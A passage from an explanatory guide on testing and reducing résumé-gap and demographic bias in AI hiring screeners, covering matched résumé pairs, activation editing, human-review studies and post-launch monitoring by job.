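The difference falls from 16.8 points to 4.8, which is the value the model gives to the colleague's two extra years of experience. The method doesn't work if the model also includes months since the first job, because training could then move the penalty onto that feature and months worked.

A developer can train a language model on both versions of each matched pair of résumés and give them the same target score. This is a form of counterfactual data augmentation, which Mao and colleagues list as an established way to reduce bias. The developer then has to test the model on new résumés, because it may have learned to treat only the training pairs equally.

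### Edit the model's internal representations

A language model turns each piece of text in a résumé into long lists of numbers called activations. Information such as a person's sex often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, with text about men tending to lie further one way and text about women further the other. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove biases that their written instructions had failed to prevent.

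They first gave each model short artificial texts about people of different races and sexes and recorded the activations. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gave the direction for that trait. They then changed every activation while the model processed real résumés:

new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The midpoint lies halfway between the two groups' average positions. If men average 4 on this scale and women average −2, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves everyone to 1. The rest of the activation stays the same.

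Across four open models, the edit always reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other texts. The side effects were small for most models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the share of applicants accepted in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

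Most customers of commercial models can't make this edit, because it requires changing the model's internal calculations. The edit is also untested on gaps. A team could look for a direction by comparing résumés with and without a gap, but gaps may not have as clear a direction as sex does, because a gap depends on the relation between several dates. Removing the direction could also make the model worse at judging whether someone's payroll work is recent enough. The team could check for this with the test that has a known answer, in which Pruitt has been out of payroll for four years.

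### Check whether human review helps

Many employers count on a recruiter to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do so when the recommendations are racially biased. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five applicants to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Four applicants were similarly qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

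Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When a simulated AI system recommended only one group, participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When its bias was moderate, their choices closely matched its recommendations. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

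Because the four main candidates were similarly qualified, participants could follow the recommendations without choosing a worse applicant. A recruiter might resist more often if the software rejected someone who was obviously stronger. The study also couldn't show how reviewers treat gaps, because the researchers removed job dates from the résumés after 40 other people who checked them said they used the dates to judge quality.

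*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more encouraging evidence from 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could search the candidate database directly or first look at a list of candidates recommended by software. The software's lists alone were less balanced by sex than the candidates recruiters found on their own. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for more people.

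Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and sex. But the contrast with the American experiment suggests that the reviewer's task matters. Recruiters at Jobindex viewed an average of 106 résumés per vacancy and could look beyond the software's choices. Participants in the experiment had five résumés and four minutes. A recruiter who only approves a list of rejections is closer to the position of those participants.

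An employer can test its reviewers the same way it tests its screener. It can place 50 test résumés from qualified people with gaps among the rejections and count how many of those rejections the reviewers overturn. If they overturn five, the review catches a tenth of these mistakes, and the employer needs to fix the screener or change the reviewers' task.

### Monitor real decisions after launch

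A penalty can appear after launch because real applicants and vacancies differ from the ones in the test. The software should record each applicant's computed gap where the scoring model and recruiters can't access it. The employer can then compare how often people with and without long gaps advance. A difference is a good reason to run matched pairs for that job, though it doesn't prove a penalty, because the groups may differ in qualifications.

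#### Check each job separately

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, May 2026), a Stanford-led study, shows how an average can hide a problem. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all processed by tools from one vendor, pymetrics. The tools assessed how applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. They didn't assess résumés, so the results are not evidence about gap penalties.

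Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.8) guideline. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper the share of applicants who applied to at least one such position is 31%.

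The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model during training, so employers still need to check the results after retraining. They should likewise check how résumé gaps are treated for each job separately.

When an employer checks many jobs, some will appear to show a penalty by chance. Before Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, 17.6% of positions appeared to disadvantage Black applicants. Jobs with few applicants are also hard to test. If only six of 40 applicants have a long gap, the employer can learn very little from their results and will learn more from matched pairs of résumés written for that job.

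#### Watch for rejection everywhere

The study also covered people who applied to several employers that use the same vendor. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications. If each position turned down that share independently, about 3% of applicants would be turned down for all four (0.418⁴). The actual rate was still higher than chance would produce after the researchers accounted for differences between positions.

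They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly assessed the same information. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many people rejected everywhere would have done the job well. But when they ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52.

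A résumé gap could have the same effect, since Pruitt's dates are the same wherever she applies. No single employer could detect this from its own records, but the vendor could. Before signing or renewing a contract, an employer can ask the vendor how many people its tools reject everywhere they apply, and whether people with gaps make up a larger share of that group than of all applicants.
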